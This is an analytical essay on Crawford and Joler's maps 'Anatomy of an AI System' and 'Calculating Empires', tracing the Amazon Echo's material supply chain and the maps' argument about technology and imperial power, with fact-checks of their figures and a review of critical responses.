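# Calculating Empires and Anatomy of an AI System: Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's maps of technology and power

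## Anatomy of an AI System: tracing one Amazon Echo from mine to waste dump

*Anatomy of an AI System* (2018) and *Calculating Empires* (2023) are large diagrams by Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social and political effects of artificial intelligence, and Vladan Joler, an artist and designer. *Anatomy of an AI System* traces a single Amazon Echo, a cylindrical speaker with the Alexa voice assistant, from the mines that supply its metals to the dump where it is discarded. *Calculating Empires* covers five centuries of communication, computation, classification and control. Both present AI as a system of mines, labour, data, machines and institutions that gives its owners lasting control over others.

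When the first map came out, Crawford was co-director of the AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University for research on AI's social effects, and a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. She has since become a professor at the University of Southern California. Joler teaches new media at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia. In 2012 he co-founded the SHARE Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet and for human rights online, and since 2015 he has led its investigative group, SHARE Lab. In *A time panorama* (2024), the critic Domenico Quaranta traces Joler's style to the group's early work. *Invisible Infrastructures* (2015) mapped the physical networks that carry packets of internet data. *Facebook Algorithmic Factory* showed how the company gathers, processes and sells what it learns about its users. Quaranta dates it to 2017, but the Victoria and Albert Museum's catalogue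 entry, *Anatomy of an AI System*, dates it to 2016.

*Anatomy of an AI System* is a work of critical cartography, the practice of making and reading maps on the assumption that every map serves a viewpoint and that people can use maps to question power. According to SHARE Lab, its forerunners are the artist Mark Lombardi, who drew the links between political and financial networks by hand, and *They Rule*, a website that shows which people sit on the boards of several large American companies. Crawford brought to the partnership a concern with extractivism, an economic pattern of taking materials, labour or data from people and places while the gains go elsewhere. The pair borrow the word from the theorists Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson, whose examples include slavery under European empires and the Bolivian silver that Indigenous people were forced to mine for the first global currency.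 Crawford and Joler propose that a voice command is another example of extractivism.

### How to read the diagram

In engineering, an exploded view is a drawing that shows a machine's parts separated but in their relative positions. Crawford and Joler apply the technique to everything an Amazon Echo depends on, and accompany the drawing with an essay in 21 parts. The essay opens with a scene from an Amazon advertisement in which a woman holding a sleeping child asks Alexa to turn on the hall lights. Crawford and Joler group what this request requires into material resources, human labour and data, and their diagram follows all three through the birth, life and death of one device.

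From left to right, the diagram starts with ore mined from the Earth's crust and ends with the discarded speaker returning to it in a heap of electronic waste. The user appears at the top, supplying Amazon with training data by asking questions. Accumulated human knowledge is at the bottom, in the texts, images and videos from which AI systems learn. Crawford and Joler regard this reliance on human-made material as a key difference between AI and other consumer technology.

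A small triangle adapted from Karl Marx's account of production recurs along the horizontal axis. Its corners stand for labour power, the means of production and the product. Workers use tools and materials to make a product, and the owner takes a profit. That product then becomes the raw material of the next triangle. A miner's ore goes to a smelter, the metal to a component maker, the components to an assembly line, and the finished speaker to a distributor and then a buyer, who eventually throws it away.

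Crawford and Joler point out that a row of triangles cannot show that each stage contains all the stages before it, so they also use a Sierpinski triangle, a fractal in which every triangle consists of smaller copies of itself. The smallest triangle holds a miner and some ore. The next adds metal processing, the one after that adds component manufacture, and the largest encloses the whole chain, with Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive at the time, at the apex. The fractal illustrates their claim about who profits from whose work but doesn't measure it, so they also present incomes and injuries. A scale on the left of the diagram gives approximate monthly salaries from zero to $16,200, and the jobs listed include those of American machine learning engineers and data scientists. Labels beside the triangles list toxic gases such as arsine and phosphine, which may put workers at risk of cancer,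 miscarriages and birth defects. Other labels list illegal working hours, crowded dormitories and the risk of suicide.

Anatomy of an AI System compares the Echo user to the chimera, the composite monster of Greek myth, because the user is at once a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product. Users are consumers because they buy the speaker, and a resource because Amazon keeps recordings of their voices. Their work is the feedback they give through ordinary use, which helps to train the software. A repeated or reworded question is evidence that the first answer failed, while a light going on or a purchase is evidence of success. Crawford and Joler do not explain why the user is also a product, and this label is the weakest of the four, at least for a speaker that people pay for.

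The essay also describes clickworkers, who are paid fractions of a cent to tag images used to train AI systems. Anyone who has picked out the squares with cars in them to pass Google's reCAPTCHA test, which checks that a user is human, has done similar work unpaid. Crawford and Joler then introduce the idea of enclosure, the turning of something held in common, such as land or knowledge, into private property. Their example is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which in 2015 gained access to the records of 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free hospital in London. They argue that a dataset can stay in public ownership while the model a company builds from it is private.

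The diagram is best understood as a reconstruction of how a device like the Echo typically comes about, not a record of one particular speaker. Much of its supply chain information comes from what journalists, campaigners and other electronics firms had already published. Intel, which has more than 19,000 suppliers, needed over four years to establish that its processors contained no tantalum from Congo, so two researchers outside Amazon had little chance of following every part. Sometimes the connection to the Echo is loose. The essay's tour of mines starts at the Salar, a Bolivian salt flat rich in lithium, but the speaker plugs into the wall, and its only link to lithium is a mobile battery base.

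### Checking the figures

Anatomy of an AI System compares Jeff Bezos with a child working in a Congolese cobalt mine. Amnesty International had found miners earning about a dollar a day, including children as young as seven. Bezos made an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018, according to the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. At a dollar a day, the child would need about 750,000 years of work without a day off to match one of his days, which is consistent with the essay's figure of "more than 700,000". However, the miner's dollar is a wage, while the Bloomberg index tracks net worth, and most of Bezos's gain came from a rise in Amazon's share price, which can also fall. Comparing salaries would have been more consistent but would have missed the point, because in Crawford and Joler's account the gains reach the top through ownership.

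Crawford and Joler's account of gutta percha is weaker. This latex, from the Southeast Asian tree *Palaquium gutta*, insulated Victorian undersea telegraph cables, and they use it to show that communication networks were consuming distant forests long before computers. They rely on the historian John Tully, whose *A Victorian Ecological Disaster* (2009) links the telegraph to the consolidation of nineteenth-century empires. They write that a mature tree gave around 300 grams of latex, that the first transatlantic cable, of 1857, needed about 250 tons, and that a single ton took around 900,000 trees.

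Those three numbers cannot all be right. At 300 grams a tree, a ton needs about 3,300 trees, and 250 tons need about 830,000. The 900,000 appears to be the total for the whole cable, misread as the requirement for one ton. PBS gives 300 tons for the same cable, which would mean a million trees, so the corrected figure is only rough. The error may not have originated with Crawford and Joler, because Quartz's *The story of the humble latex* contains the same one, from the same inputs. The per-ton figure also conflicts with an estimate of 88 million trees for the entire global cable network, which the historian Eleanor Choo (2026) cites in *Supplying and sustaining the nervous system of the world (c.1850 to 1939)*. At 900,000 trees a ton, those trees would have yielded less than 100 tons, which is less than half of what the first Atlantic cable used.

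The tree survived, although the essay says it was already extinct when the British banned harvesting in 1883. Its population collapsed in some regions. By the 1880s it had nearly vanished from Singapore and parts of the Malay Peninsula, Quartz reports, and in one region of Sarawak, on Borneo, collectors felled an estimated three million trees in 20 years. But Peter Wilkie, a taxonomist at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh, found a plantation still standing in Java in 2016 and thinks that wild trees elsewhere have probably recovered. The species survives even in Singapore, where the parks board, NParks, lists it as native and critically endangered in *Palaquium gutta (Hook.) Baill*.

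Choo also complicates the politics of the story. By her account, local rulers and traders controlled access to the forests until 1900, and European cable makers depended on them. The most powerful man in Johor, Temenggong Daeng Ibrahim, declared a royal monopoly on the latex and forcibly moved whole Indigenous communities to search for it. The trade was so profitable that his son could later take the throne. Merchants also had reason to exaggerate the scarcity, since it raised their prices. Crawford and Joler's broad lesson still holds, because the trade involved plenty of coercion and destroyed forests. But wealth did not simply drain from Malaya to Britain, since a Malay elite kept a good part of the gains.

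The essay repeats an estimate that one container ship can emit as much pollution as 50 million cars, but it doesn't specify that this pollution is sulphur oxides, gases that damage the lungs and contribute to acid rain. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Fifty Million To One* explains the calculation, which compares a large ship at sea for 280 days a year with a car driven 15,000 kilometres. *The basic facts* (2018), a fact-check by the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, found the ratio feasible if the cars burn fuel with very little sulphur. Europe then allowed 0.001% sulphur in road fuel, against 3.5% for ships on the open sea, and that gap accounts for most of the effect. The world's cars, however, emit two to four times as much carbon dioxide as its ships. The comparison is also out of date, because the sulphur limit for ships fell to 0.5% in January 2020. That change cut shipping's sulphur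 oxide emissions by about 70%, according to *Reduced limit on sulphur in marine fuel oil implemented smoothly through 2020*, published by the UN's International Maritime Organization.

Crawford and Joler's essay describes Amazon patent number 9,280,157, which shows a metal cage in which a worker could ride through a warehouse on the same motorised system that moves the shelves. The essay calls it "an extraordinary illustration of worker alienation". Dave Clark, Amazon's head of operations, replied on Twitter that "even bad ideas get submitted for patents" and that the company had never used the design and had no plans to, as CBS News reported in *Amazon's patent for caging workers was "bad" idea, exec admits*. The cage was meant to protect people who had to walk among fast-moving robots. In the full message, which Business Insider reproduced, Clark added that Amazon had found a better solution,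 a small vest that makes nearby robots stop. The patent is thus poor evidence about conditions in any warehouse. It is better evidence of what the company's engineers were willing to draw, though Amazon's preference for the vest is a reason not to read too much into that either.

### What companies now disclose about energy and water

In 2018 Crawford and Joler could say little about how much energy a voice command uses. They wrote that the public had only a vague idea of the physical resources large AI systems require, and they quoted a Greenpeace report that called Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, almost completely non-transparent about its energy footprint. More figures are now available, chiefly from Google. *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?* (Daniel Laurent, 2026) reports Google's estimate that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps in May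 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about a minute and a half, and 0.26 millilitres of water, or roughly five drops. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has given a similar estimate for his own company.

If those figures are right, a single answer uses few resources, and the essay's description of a "vast planetary network" behind each small convenience can mislead readers who take it as a measure of what one request uses. But the estimate leaves out the water that power plants consume to generate the electricity. Researchers who include it get a far higher figure, as Ritoban Mukherjee (2026) explains in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. The estimate also excludes images, video and the training of the model. Because it is a median, half of all prompts use more, possibly much more, so multiplying it by the number of prompts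 does not give the total.

Google's total electricity consumption, however, rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, the largest increase in the company's history, according to the climate writer Ketan Joshi (2026) in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*. Joshi thinks generative AI is almost certainly the reason, but the total cannot confirm this because it also covers everything else Google runs. A billion median prompts a day would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the increase. The rest could have come from training, heavier kinds of use or services unrelated to AI, none of which the per-prompt figure measures.

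Joshi notes that Amazon stopped disclosing its electricity data a few years ago, so Crawford and Joler's 2018 complaint still applies to the company. Fuller disclosure would not have satisfied them, because they argued that transparency often does little to shift power unless people also have real choices and can hold companies to account. Figures for electricity and water use also leave out the wages of miners and image taggers.

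Crawford and Joler developed parts of the argument in separate projects before *Calculating Empires*. *Excavating AI* (2019), by Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, examines the politics of the datasets used to train machine learning systems. Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) looks beyond a single speaker to the social, environmental and political harms of AI in general, and connects them to colonialism and surveillance. Joler's *New Extractivism* (2021), a map with a narrated animation, develops the Echo map's concept of extractivism further. Quaranta sees it as a step towards the larger historical map.

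## Calculating Empires: what the map shows and what it argues

*Anatomy of an AI System* follows one device across the planet, while *Calculating Empires* traces the ideas and machines behind such devices back through five centuries. Crawford and Joler first showed the later map in Milan in November 2023, when generative AI had just become a mass product. Crawford was frustrated that people discussed generative AI as if it had come out of science fiction. In a podcast interview recorded days after the opening (the Engelberg Center's *Calculating Empires*), she blamed "technological presentism", the pair's term for treating current technology as if it had no history.

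The work consists of two black panels covered in white drawings and short texts. Each is 3 metres high and a little over 12 metres long, according to the *Calculating Empires* page of Knowing Machines, the AI research project that Crawford leads. In Milan the panels faced each other in a dark room. Time runs from the 16th century at the bottom to the present at the top, and topics run from left to right. A visitor can look straight up to follow one topic through the centuries, or walk along the wall to see what was happening in many fields at about the same time.

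Crawford and Joler list 32 topics in the menu of the online version, which Quaranta dates to June 2024. Nine belong to the panel on communication and computation. They start with communication devices and interfaces, followed by infrastructure such as telegraph cables and satellites, and then the organisation of data, algorithms, models, human computers, hardware and unconventional computing. The other 23 belong to the panel on classification and control. They start with time, education, emotions and intelligence, and the human body, followed by prisons, policing, borders and bureaucracy. Colonialism and economic systems come next, then the layers of the planet, from rock to outer space, and finally architecture, surveillance and the military.

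The panels are the same length, but the classification panel covers more topics, so each gets about half a metre of wall on average, compared with about 1.3 metres on the communication panel. Crawford and Joler (2023) call colonialism the heart of the work in their online essay *Calculating Empires*, but it is one of the 23 topics on the more crowded classification panel.

Sources differ on how much the map contains. The online essay mentions "hundreds of individual drawings and texts". The leaflet for Crawford and Joler's Milan exhibition, *Calculating Empires*, says thousands, and Crawford told the Engelberg Center that there were over 40,000 nodes, illustrations and stories. The panels cover about 72 square metres, so 40,000 items would each have a patch roughly 4 centimetres square, enough for an icon and a line or two of small type. Crawford was probably counting every point and label.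 That doesn't explain the gap between hundreds and thousands, since both figures refer to drawings and texts.

### How Crawford and Joler made it

The research began in earnest at the start of the pandemic, when Crawford could spend a whole month on the 1750s. She and Joler consulted historians of science, some of whom proposed new topics. Architecture is on the map because Fred Turner, a professor and friend of Crawford's, told her it belonged there as a system of control. The topic now runs from Gothic cathedrals through Baron Haussmann's rebuilding of Paris, which Crawford describes as riot control, to the spikes that keep homeless people off public benches.

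Joler said that a writer who tires of a subject can avoid it, but on a map an unfinished history of mathematical logic leaves a visible hole. Crawford and Joler could take months to work from one end of the map to the other, and by the time they returned to the start, their drawing style had changed. They then spent roughly the last six months removing material. The wall could not be much taller than 3 metres, because people had to be able to read it while standing.

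In November 2023 Joler said the map had taken about four years. Crawford told Ayesha Adonais, in *From Cartography to Code* (2025), that they had developed its visual language over five. AIthropology Lab's *Radar — Power, Drawn* (2026) notes that the Spanish newspaper El País reported nine years. That figure probably covers their whole partnership, since they had been working together for just over seven years when the map opened.

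The drawing style may have drifted, but Crawford says the icons keep their meanings throughout the map, so one symbol always marks a court case and another a book. Joler said he and Crawford deliberately left many events and technologies unconnected so that viewers could make their own links. He calls the map a navigational chart and points out that nobody reads an ordinary map village by village.

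This openness has limits. Crawford also calls the work a "visual manifesto", and viewers can infer much of its argument from where items are placed, even without connecting lines. AIthropology Lab describes a region covering recent history where "Financialization of everything" appears among cryptocurrencies, venture capital, financial deregulation and tax havens, and "Corporate colonialism" appears near data extraction and the concentration of wealth.

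Visitors can add pencil notes to two large handmade books of the map, printed on semi-transparent paper so that the timelines overlap. Crawford and Joler collect the notes at the end of each exhibition. They also change the map from venue to venue. In Venice, for example, they added material on the Arsenale, the historic shipyard where the work was on show. Joler is less interested in extending the top of the map each year than in revising the 16th and 17th centuries at the bottom.

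In July 2025 Crawford and Joler told Adonais that they were turning the map into a book, which did not appear to be out by December 2026. Crawford's *The Time of AI*, which the literary agency Agence Eliane Benisti lists for 2026, is a separate book about how generative AI is changing culture and work.

### From museum collections to AI training data

Crawford's example of how to read the map starts with museums, which in the late 18th and early 19th centuries were collecting objects from Indigenous communities around the world. A visitor who looks up from there sees physical collections give way to collections of data and then, in the 2010s, to the datasets developers use to train AI. The online essay also includes film and television archives and data brokers (companies that trade in personal information) in this history. Crawford sees one idea throughout it, taking from others to enrich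 yourself, and thinks technology companies adopted that idea as a founding principle.

She also calls the map "a collection of rhymes", which is a fair description of this path. Museum collecting resembles data collecting, but that does not show that the people who built AI datasets learned anything from museums. Beside the map in Milan, the pair exhibited objects that suggest a firmer connection, including microfilm of the 1860 US census and a set of IBM punch cards from 1972. Herman Hollerith built his punch card machines to process the 1890 census, and his company later became part of IBM, so a state's method of counting its population led directly to the computer industry.

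The comparison with museums also leaves out a difference in what people lose. A community no longer has a carving once a museum takes it, but a photograph stays where it was when a company copies it. The photographer instead loses control over how others use the picture and any share of their earnings from it, which is closer to enclosure than to the seizure of an object.

### From physiognomy to emotion detection

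Another path leads up the classification panel through emotions, intelligence, the body and biometrics. In the part AIthropology Lab describes, orthopaedic devices straighten children's bodies, doctors diagnose women with hysteria, and by the 20th century emotion has become something to measure, classify, medicate and sell.

Knowing Machines says the Milan display cases held examples of objects and books illustrated on the map. The items below come from Crawford and Joler's list for that exhibition, and the dates are those of the copies on show. The two Amazon patents were one floor down, with the Echo map.

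| Date | Item | What people hoped to learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | James W. Redfield, *Comparative Physiognomy* | Character, from a person's resemblance to an animal |
| 1889 | Cesare Lombroso, *L'uomo delinquente* | Criminal tendencies, from physical features |
| 1897 | Charles Darwin, *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* | Emotion, from faces and gestures |
| 1900 | French police card using Alphonse Bertillon's method | Identity, from body measurements |
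| 1916 | *The Measurement of Intelligence* | Intelligence, from test questions |
| 1971 | Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale kit | Intelligence, from puzzles and questions |
| c. 1975 | Stoelting polygraph | Deception, from signs such as pulse and breathing |
| 2018 | Amazon patent on the "physical and emotional characteristics of users" | Health and emotion, from the voice |
| 2023 | Amazon patent on "call based emotion detection" | Emotion, from calls |

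The leaflet credits the 1916 book to "Simon Binet", merging the names of Théodore Simon and Alfred Binet, the Frenchmen who devised an early intelligence test. Lewis Terman, the American psychologist who adapted their test, wrote the book of that title and year. The error matters because Binet wanted to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, while Terman, a eugenicist, expected testing to reduce the number of children born to people he called feeble-minded.

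Joler told the Engelberg Center that face and emotion recognition rest on "deep histories of wrong ideas", such as the belief that people can recognise criminals by their faces. This is a better criticism of emotion recognition than of face recognition. Redfield and Lombroso claimed to read a person's inner nature from the outside, and software that infers feelings from a voice rests on a similar claim. Police used Bertillon's cards for a more modest purpose, comparing a suspect's measurements with those on file to find out whether they had arrested the same person before. Face recognition does this too, and much of the worry about it concerns what governments can do when it works.

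Like the patent for the worker cage, the two Amazon patents don't establish that the company ever put the idea to use.

### Why the map starts around 1500

Crawford and Joler start the map at 1500 because two developments coincided around then, though Crawford accepts that a history of technology and power could go back to the earliest written records. Better ships and navigational instruments allowed European powers to travel further, seize land and subjugate Indigenous peoples. The printing press changed who could spread information and how far. The map includes a complaint about information overload from readers in the 1500s, who protested that there were more books than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *Field Notes from Venice* (2025), by Aragüez, le Roux and colleagues, Crawford and Joler add that capitalism was taking shape in the same period.

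Crawford and Joler call the work a genealogy, after Michel Foucault's method of tracing the mixed origins of a present practice in order to question it. Foucault described his aim as "a history of the present". Crawford told Adonais that she and Joler look for "lines of descent, rupture and confluence" and reject the story in which great men carry history from one step to the next.

Their other model is the historian Fernand Braudel, who studied the *longue durée*, the slow changes in geography, environment and society that outlast any one ruler or generation. His influence may explain why a map about technology includes rocks, oceans and the atmosphere.

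Crawford and Joler draw on Foucault and Braudel, whose approaches to history fit together awkwardly. Foucault's genealogy looks for breaks and accidents, so that the present seems less inevitable, while Braudel was interested in what persists. Joler is closer to Braudel when he says that the same patterns of exploitation appear in every century. Crawford is closer to Foucault when she cites the historian of science Lorraine Daston, who thinks history can unsettle present certainties and enlarge people's sense of what is possible. Crawford and Joler want viewers to believe that things could be otherwise, but this becomes harder the more the map convinces viewers that the pattern always returns.

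The phrase "informatics of domination" comes from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who used it in the 1980s for the networks of information and control that she saw replacing older hierarchies. Crawford and Joler say they took her call to map these networks literally. For the map's visual style, Crawford credits the art historian Aby Warburg, who spent the 1920s arranging photographs side by side on black panels to show how gestures and symbols recur across centuries. Warburg died in 1929 with his picture atlas unfinished, and Crawford took comfort from his example of a project that may be too big for one lifetime.

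### The argument, step by step

At its strongest, Crawford and Joler's argument goes like this:

1. Today's technology companies rest on centuries of extraction and enclosure. They could become so large and profitable only because earlier empires had already seized land, opened mines, built communication networks and turned common resources into private property.
2. Empires have repeatedly used technology to centralise power. Ships, maps, prisons and telegraphs extended what rulers could see and control, and AI now does the same for the companies and governments that run it.
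3. Such systems become invisible through daily use. People stop noticing them and stop asking who runs them, while corporate secrecy and long supply chains hide the rest.
4. People should therefore judge AI as an infrastructure of power, by who owns it, who pays for it and who sets its rules. How new or clever it seems is a poor guide.

"Infrastructure of power" fits Crawford and Joler's view of AI as a system that gives its owners lasting control over others, though the phrase is not their own.

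The map's best-documented claim is that empires have repeatedly used technology to centralise power. Haussmann's Paris, colonial land surveys and Bertillon's police files are among its many examples. Crawford goes further and says that empires have "always" done this. A map that starts in 1500 and concentrates on European expansion cannot establish that, though Rome and Han China, which both ran censuses, would probably help her case.

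The selection of examples is a bigger problem. Crawford said that a history of revolts and resistance would need a different map, because people first have to see what they are fighting. Leaving that history out is reasonable in a study of empire, but the remaining examples cannot show whether technology usually centralises power or only often does. The printing press, one of the pair's two reasons for starting in 1500, also helped Martin Luther defy the Pope.

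The claim about extraction and enclosure is only partly documented. Empire and computing have material connections, such as the rainforest latex around Victorian telegraph cables that the Echo essay describes. These connections support the view that technology companies inherited a great deal from empires, but they don't establish that the companies could not have grown so large without that inheritance. To show that, Crawford and Joler would have to compare technology companies with industries that owed less to colonial wealth.

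The idea that technologies become invisible comes more from the texts accompanying the map than from the map. A timeline can record when the telephone arrived much better than when people stopped thinking about it. In the Milan leaflet, Crawford and Joler predicted that generative AI would "soon melt into normalcy". So far this is half right at best, since many people now use it routinely but the public still argues about it constantly. Their 2025 text in *Field Notes from Venice* repeats the general claim that technologies become invisible, but not the prediction about generative AI.

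The conclusion about how to judge AI is a value judgement, which history cannot prove. Someone could accept everything on the map and still think that what AI systems can do matters more than who owns them. The map gives a reason to ask about ownership, cost and rules before treating AI as a purely technical matter, but the answers depend on current evidence such as company accounts, contracts and laws. The Echo map is more direct on these questions because it names one company and shows the pay of miners beside that of engineers.

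Neither Crawford nor Joler claims to have a remedy. Joler says audiences ask him for one after almost every lecture, but he sees his task as drawing the blueprint so that others can organise. He doubts that better design or a single political decision would be enough, because he thinks the problem lies in the values on which people built these systems.

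## How curators and scholars have judged the maps

Museums and prize juries have praised both maps. *Anatomy of an AI System* has appeared in more than a hundred exhibitions, according to Powerhouse's *Calculating Empires Wins Silver Lion at 2025 Venice Biennale* (2025). The Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York owns it, as do the Victoria and Albert Museum and the Design Museum in London. Joler says in NERO's *Critical Cartography* (2024) that workshops and university courses often use it as a starting point. It has also led to new art, such as Simon Denny's small paper sculpture of the worker cage from Amazon's patent. Quaranta reports that the Milan exhibition opened with this sculpture.

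### Exhibitions, prizes and collections

*Calculating Empires* premiered at Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan on 23 November 2023 and ran until 29 January 2024. By May 2025 it had travelled to Berlin, Enschede, Paris, Tokyo and Gijón. In 2024 it won the Grand Prize for Artistic Exploration in S+T+ARTS, the European Commission's competition for work that joins science, technology and the arts.

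In May 2025 *Calculating Empires* won the Silver Lion for a promising participation at the Venice Architecture Biennale. The jurors, Hans Ulrich Obrist, Paola Antonelli and Mpho Matsipa, praised it for making "visible the invisible both in space and in time" and for helping people to understand the present and build alternative futures, according to La Biennale di Venezia's *The awards of the Biennale Architettura 2025* (2025). The same Biennale gave its Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement to Donna Haraway, whose "informatics of domination" had inspired Crawford and Joler.

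MoMA has since acquired the digital version. It is one of 30 works in *Full Disclosure*, the museum's first exhibition devoted to information design, which runs from 27 September 2026 to 13 June 2027.

The Venice prize and the New York exhibition are not fully independent judgements, because Antonelli, a senior curator at MoMA, was involved in both. She interviewed Crawford about the map for *Kate Crawford on Technology and Power*, an episode of Design Emergency, a podcast she co-founded. She later sat on the Venice jury and co-organised the New York exhibition, *Full Disclosure*. However, curators often follow work they admire, and Antonelli was one of three jurors in Venice.

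The juries also borrowed much of their language from the artists. The Venice jurors listed "colonialism, militarization, automation and enclosure", four patterns that Crawford and Joler's essay lists in the same order. Ars Electronica, the Austrian arts organisation that published the S+T+ARTS jury's statement, printed it alongside a description of the work. Both texts contrast the map with "short-termism in technology criticism and art". The prizes are good evidence that jurors found the map impressive and timely, but not that anyone checked the history it presents.

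Aragüez and colleagues, historians who edit the journal *Architectural Histories*, invited contributors from seven national pavilions in Venice to write about their research. *Calculating Empires* was the only exhibit they chose from the main exhibition, which they found often "ahistorical and lacking in critical analysis". They were looking for new knowledge or an unexpected angle, but they published Crawford and Joler's own text and deliberately added no critical interpretation.

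Detailed criticism of the map is much harder to find than praise. In a 2024 review for *NECSUS*, a European journal of media studies, Quaranta considers two objections but concludes strongly in the map's favour.

### Too much to read

Quaranta at first found the exhibition overwhelming, with too much to absorb in a few hours. He thought Crawford and Joler could have offered something more linear, like the narrated animation in Joler's *New Extractivism*. Then he decided that the excess was deliberate, "not a bug but a feature". Doug Belshaw, in *Informatics of domination*, shares the online map but admits that he never knows what to do with so much information in one place.

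Crawford defends the maps' density in the same words as Quaranta. She told Adonais that people are training themselves out of the ability to handle complexity, and that they will never deal with climate change, geopolitics or AI without that ability. In their essay, Crawford and Joler recommend reading slowly, which they call "a radical act in an era of speed and simplification".

Reading the whole map would take about 56 hours at five seconds for each of the 40,000 items Crawford counted, so almost every visitor will read only a small sample. That suits exploration, and Joler compares the map to *Zelda*, a video game in which players wander at their own pace. But it makes the map's argument harder to assess, because someone who has read a twentieth of the map cannot tell whether the rest fits the pattern.

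Density can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Joler told Ábris Gryllus in *Total(itarian) Design* (2024) that people often assume anything resembling a data visualisation is objectively true, and that he plays with this expectation. He said some entries are quotations with an author and a year, while others are abstract diagrams from the pair's "own conceptual experiments". When MoMA (2026) announced *Full Disclosure*, Antonelli said that information designers offer "clearly sourced, specific, and explanatory" views that leave room for interpretation. The dated quotations come close to that standard, and the experiments leave plenty of room for interpretation, but a visitor would need to know which entries are experiments.

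### Using a map to criticise maps

Quaranta also objects that maps are themselves tools of domination. The first cartographers were colonialists, he writes, and to know a territory is to control it. Joler largely agrees. He told Adonais that maps are "a form of military technology", which he appropriates to criticise the powerful. He also admitted an "internal irony" in categorising everything while criticising classification. He cites as one precedent Laibach, a group from the Yugoslav avant-garde that adopted the imagery of authority.

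Joler told Gryllus that he draws as an individual outside the machinery of power, exploring hidden structures with a small torch. Crawford, unlike Joler, is not really an outsider, since in 2025 she was still a senior principal researcher at Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the industry that the map criticises. That doesn't make her criticism wrong, and it may have given her a closer view.

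The objection is weak as a charge of complicity. Colonial surveys were dangerous because officials could use them to tax people and seize their land, but a drawing on a gallery wall gives nobody that power. The objection to classification is harder to answer. Quaranta thinks Crawford and Joler hand their power back to viewers by letting them choose their own route, but every route runs through 32 topics that someone else has defined.

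### Who chooses the examples

AIthropology Lab points out that a mapmaker also decides which relationships to show. A start date, a category and a line between two events are all interpretations. In NERO, Joler likewise describes his recent maps as "cognitive mapping" rather than data visualisation, and says every point or line is a choice. Crawford and Joler call the work "necessarily partial, subjective", and Joler told Gryllus that anyone who reinterprets history in this way is bound to be "wrong" in some sense.

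This candour is not a complete answer, because the map is more than a personal statement. Crawford and Joler also make the general claim that empires have used technology to centralise power, but they give no rule for deciding which technologies belong on the wall. They could leave out any technology that didn't fit the pattern, so no finding could count against it.

Another work in *Full Disclosure* avoids this problem. Forensic Architecture and Forensic Oceanography, two groups that investigate state violence, reconstructed the Italian government's seizure of the *Iuventa*, a rescue ship in the Mediterranean. They combined satellite images, ship-tracking data, 3D models and eyewitness testimony to support the crew's legal defence. A prosecutor could have answered with evidence that the ship was somewhere else. An equivalent test of *Calculating Empires* would be to take a list of major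 technologies compiled by someone other than Crawford and Joler and check whether each one concentrated power or spread it.

Visitors' pencil notes provide only limited outside correction. Crawford told Adonais that she wanted people to write things like "This happened in my town", which would make the map richer without testing its argument.

Crawford and Joler's topic menu for the map has no heading for revolts, strikes, abolition or independence movements. An entry on a slave revolt could still appear under colonialism or policing, so the headings are evidence of the pair's priorities but not a full record of what they drew. Joler's experience in Serbia suggests that a topic on resistance could add a history of how people organise. About a year after he and Crawford finished the map, a student uprising began there that, he told Gryllus, "nobody anticipated". He said his research had helped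 him recognise the students' assemblies as forms of organising that were perhaps 100 or 150 years old.

None of the headings names a particular empire, but the online essay starts with European expansion and mentions no empire outside Europe. This leaves out part of the story even where Europeans were in charge, as Spain was at Potosí, the Bolivian silver mine. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian argues that Potosí's silver mattered chiefly because of demand from the Chinese empire, which had little interest in most other European goods.

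### Imperial origins and cheap print

Two further tests of the historical argument are this report's own and do not come from Quaranta or AIthropology Lab. The first is whether a technology's origin in empire reveals anything about its value today, and on its own it doesn't. Dentists still fill root canals with gutta percha, the latex that insulated Victorian telegraph cables, and the destruction of the forests that supplied it is no reason to think a filling will fail.

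Crawford and Joler could reply that they use genealogy to question a practice, not to condemn it for its origins. That is fair, and origins do matter when an old fault survives. Emotion recognition software, for instance, may repeat the mistake of physiognomy. Researchers can test for this by comparing the software's output with what people feel. The history gives them a reason to run the test, but whether anyone uses the software should depend on the result.

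The other test is whether technologies that spread power weaken the pattern. Cheap print is the obvious example, and its effects went well beyond Luther. Slobodian recounts Benedict Anderson's influential argument that commercial printing helped people of European descent in Latin America imagine themselves as communities separate from the imperial centre. On Anderson's account, printing helped create the nationalism that broke up Spain's American empire.

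A defender of the map could answer that the new countries' elites often went on dominating Indigenous people, so power changed hands without spreading very far. There is a lot of truth in this, but the pattern becomes impossible to refute if a new elite counts as more of the same and wider access counts as a passing exception. A narrower claim would be more useful, for example that technology centralises power when only a few organisations can afford to run it. Many printers could buy a press, but few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models. Cheap print would then help to explain the pattern rather than contradict it, and a large fall in the cost of AI would test the claim.

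### Is "empire" the right word?

Slobodian doesn't discuss *Calculating Empires*, but he quotes Crawford's remark that "AI is in its empire era" as an example of a wider habit of invoking empire. He thinks such language helps to mobilise people but often stays "in the register of polemic rather than analysis". He argues that historical empires usually delegated power rather than controlling everything from the centre. They relied on local intermediaries, sometimes called compradors, who profited from the arrangement. The rulers of Johor who controlled the gutta percha trade are a good example. If Slobodian is right, a map about how empires centralised power shows only part of how they ruled.

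He also thinks critics overlook what users gain. People enjoy their phones, and more than half of Americans have a financial stake in technology companies, either directly or through pensions and other funds. He suggests calling such users "digital creoles", because they are exploited but also benefit. Slobodian acknowledges that this applies mainly to rich countries. The Congolese miner in *Anatomy of an AI System*, for example, is unlikely to have a pension invested in Amazon.

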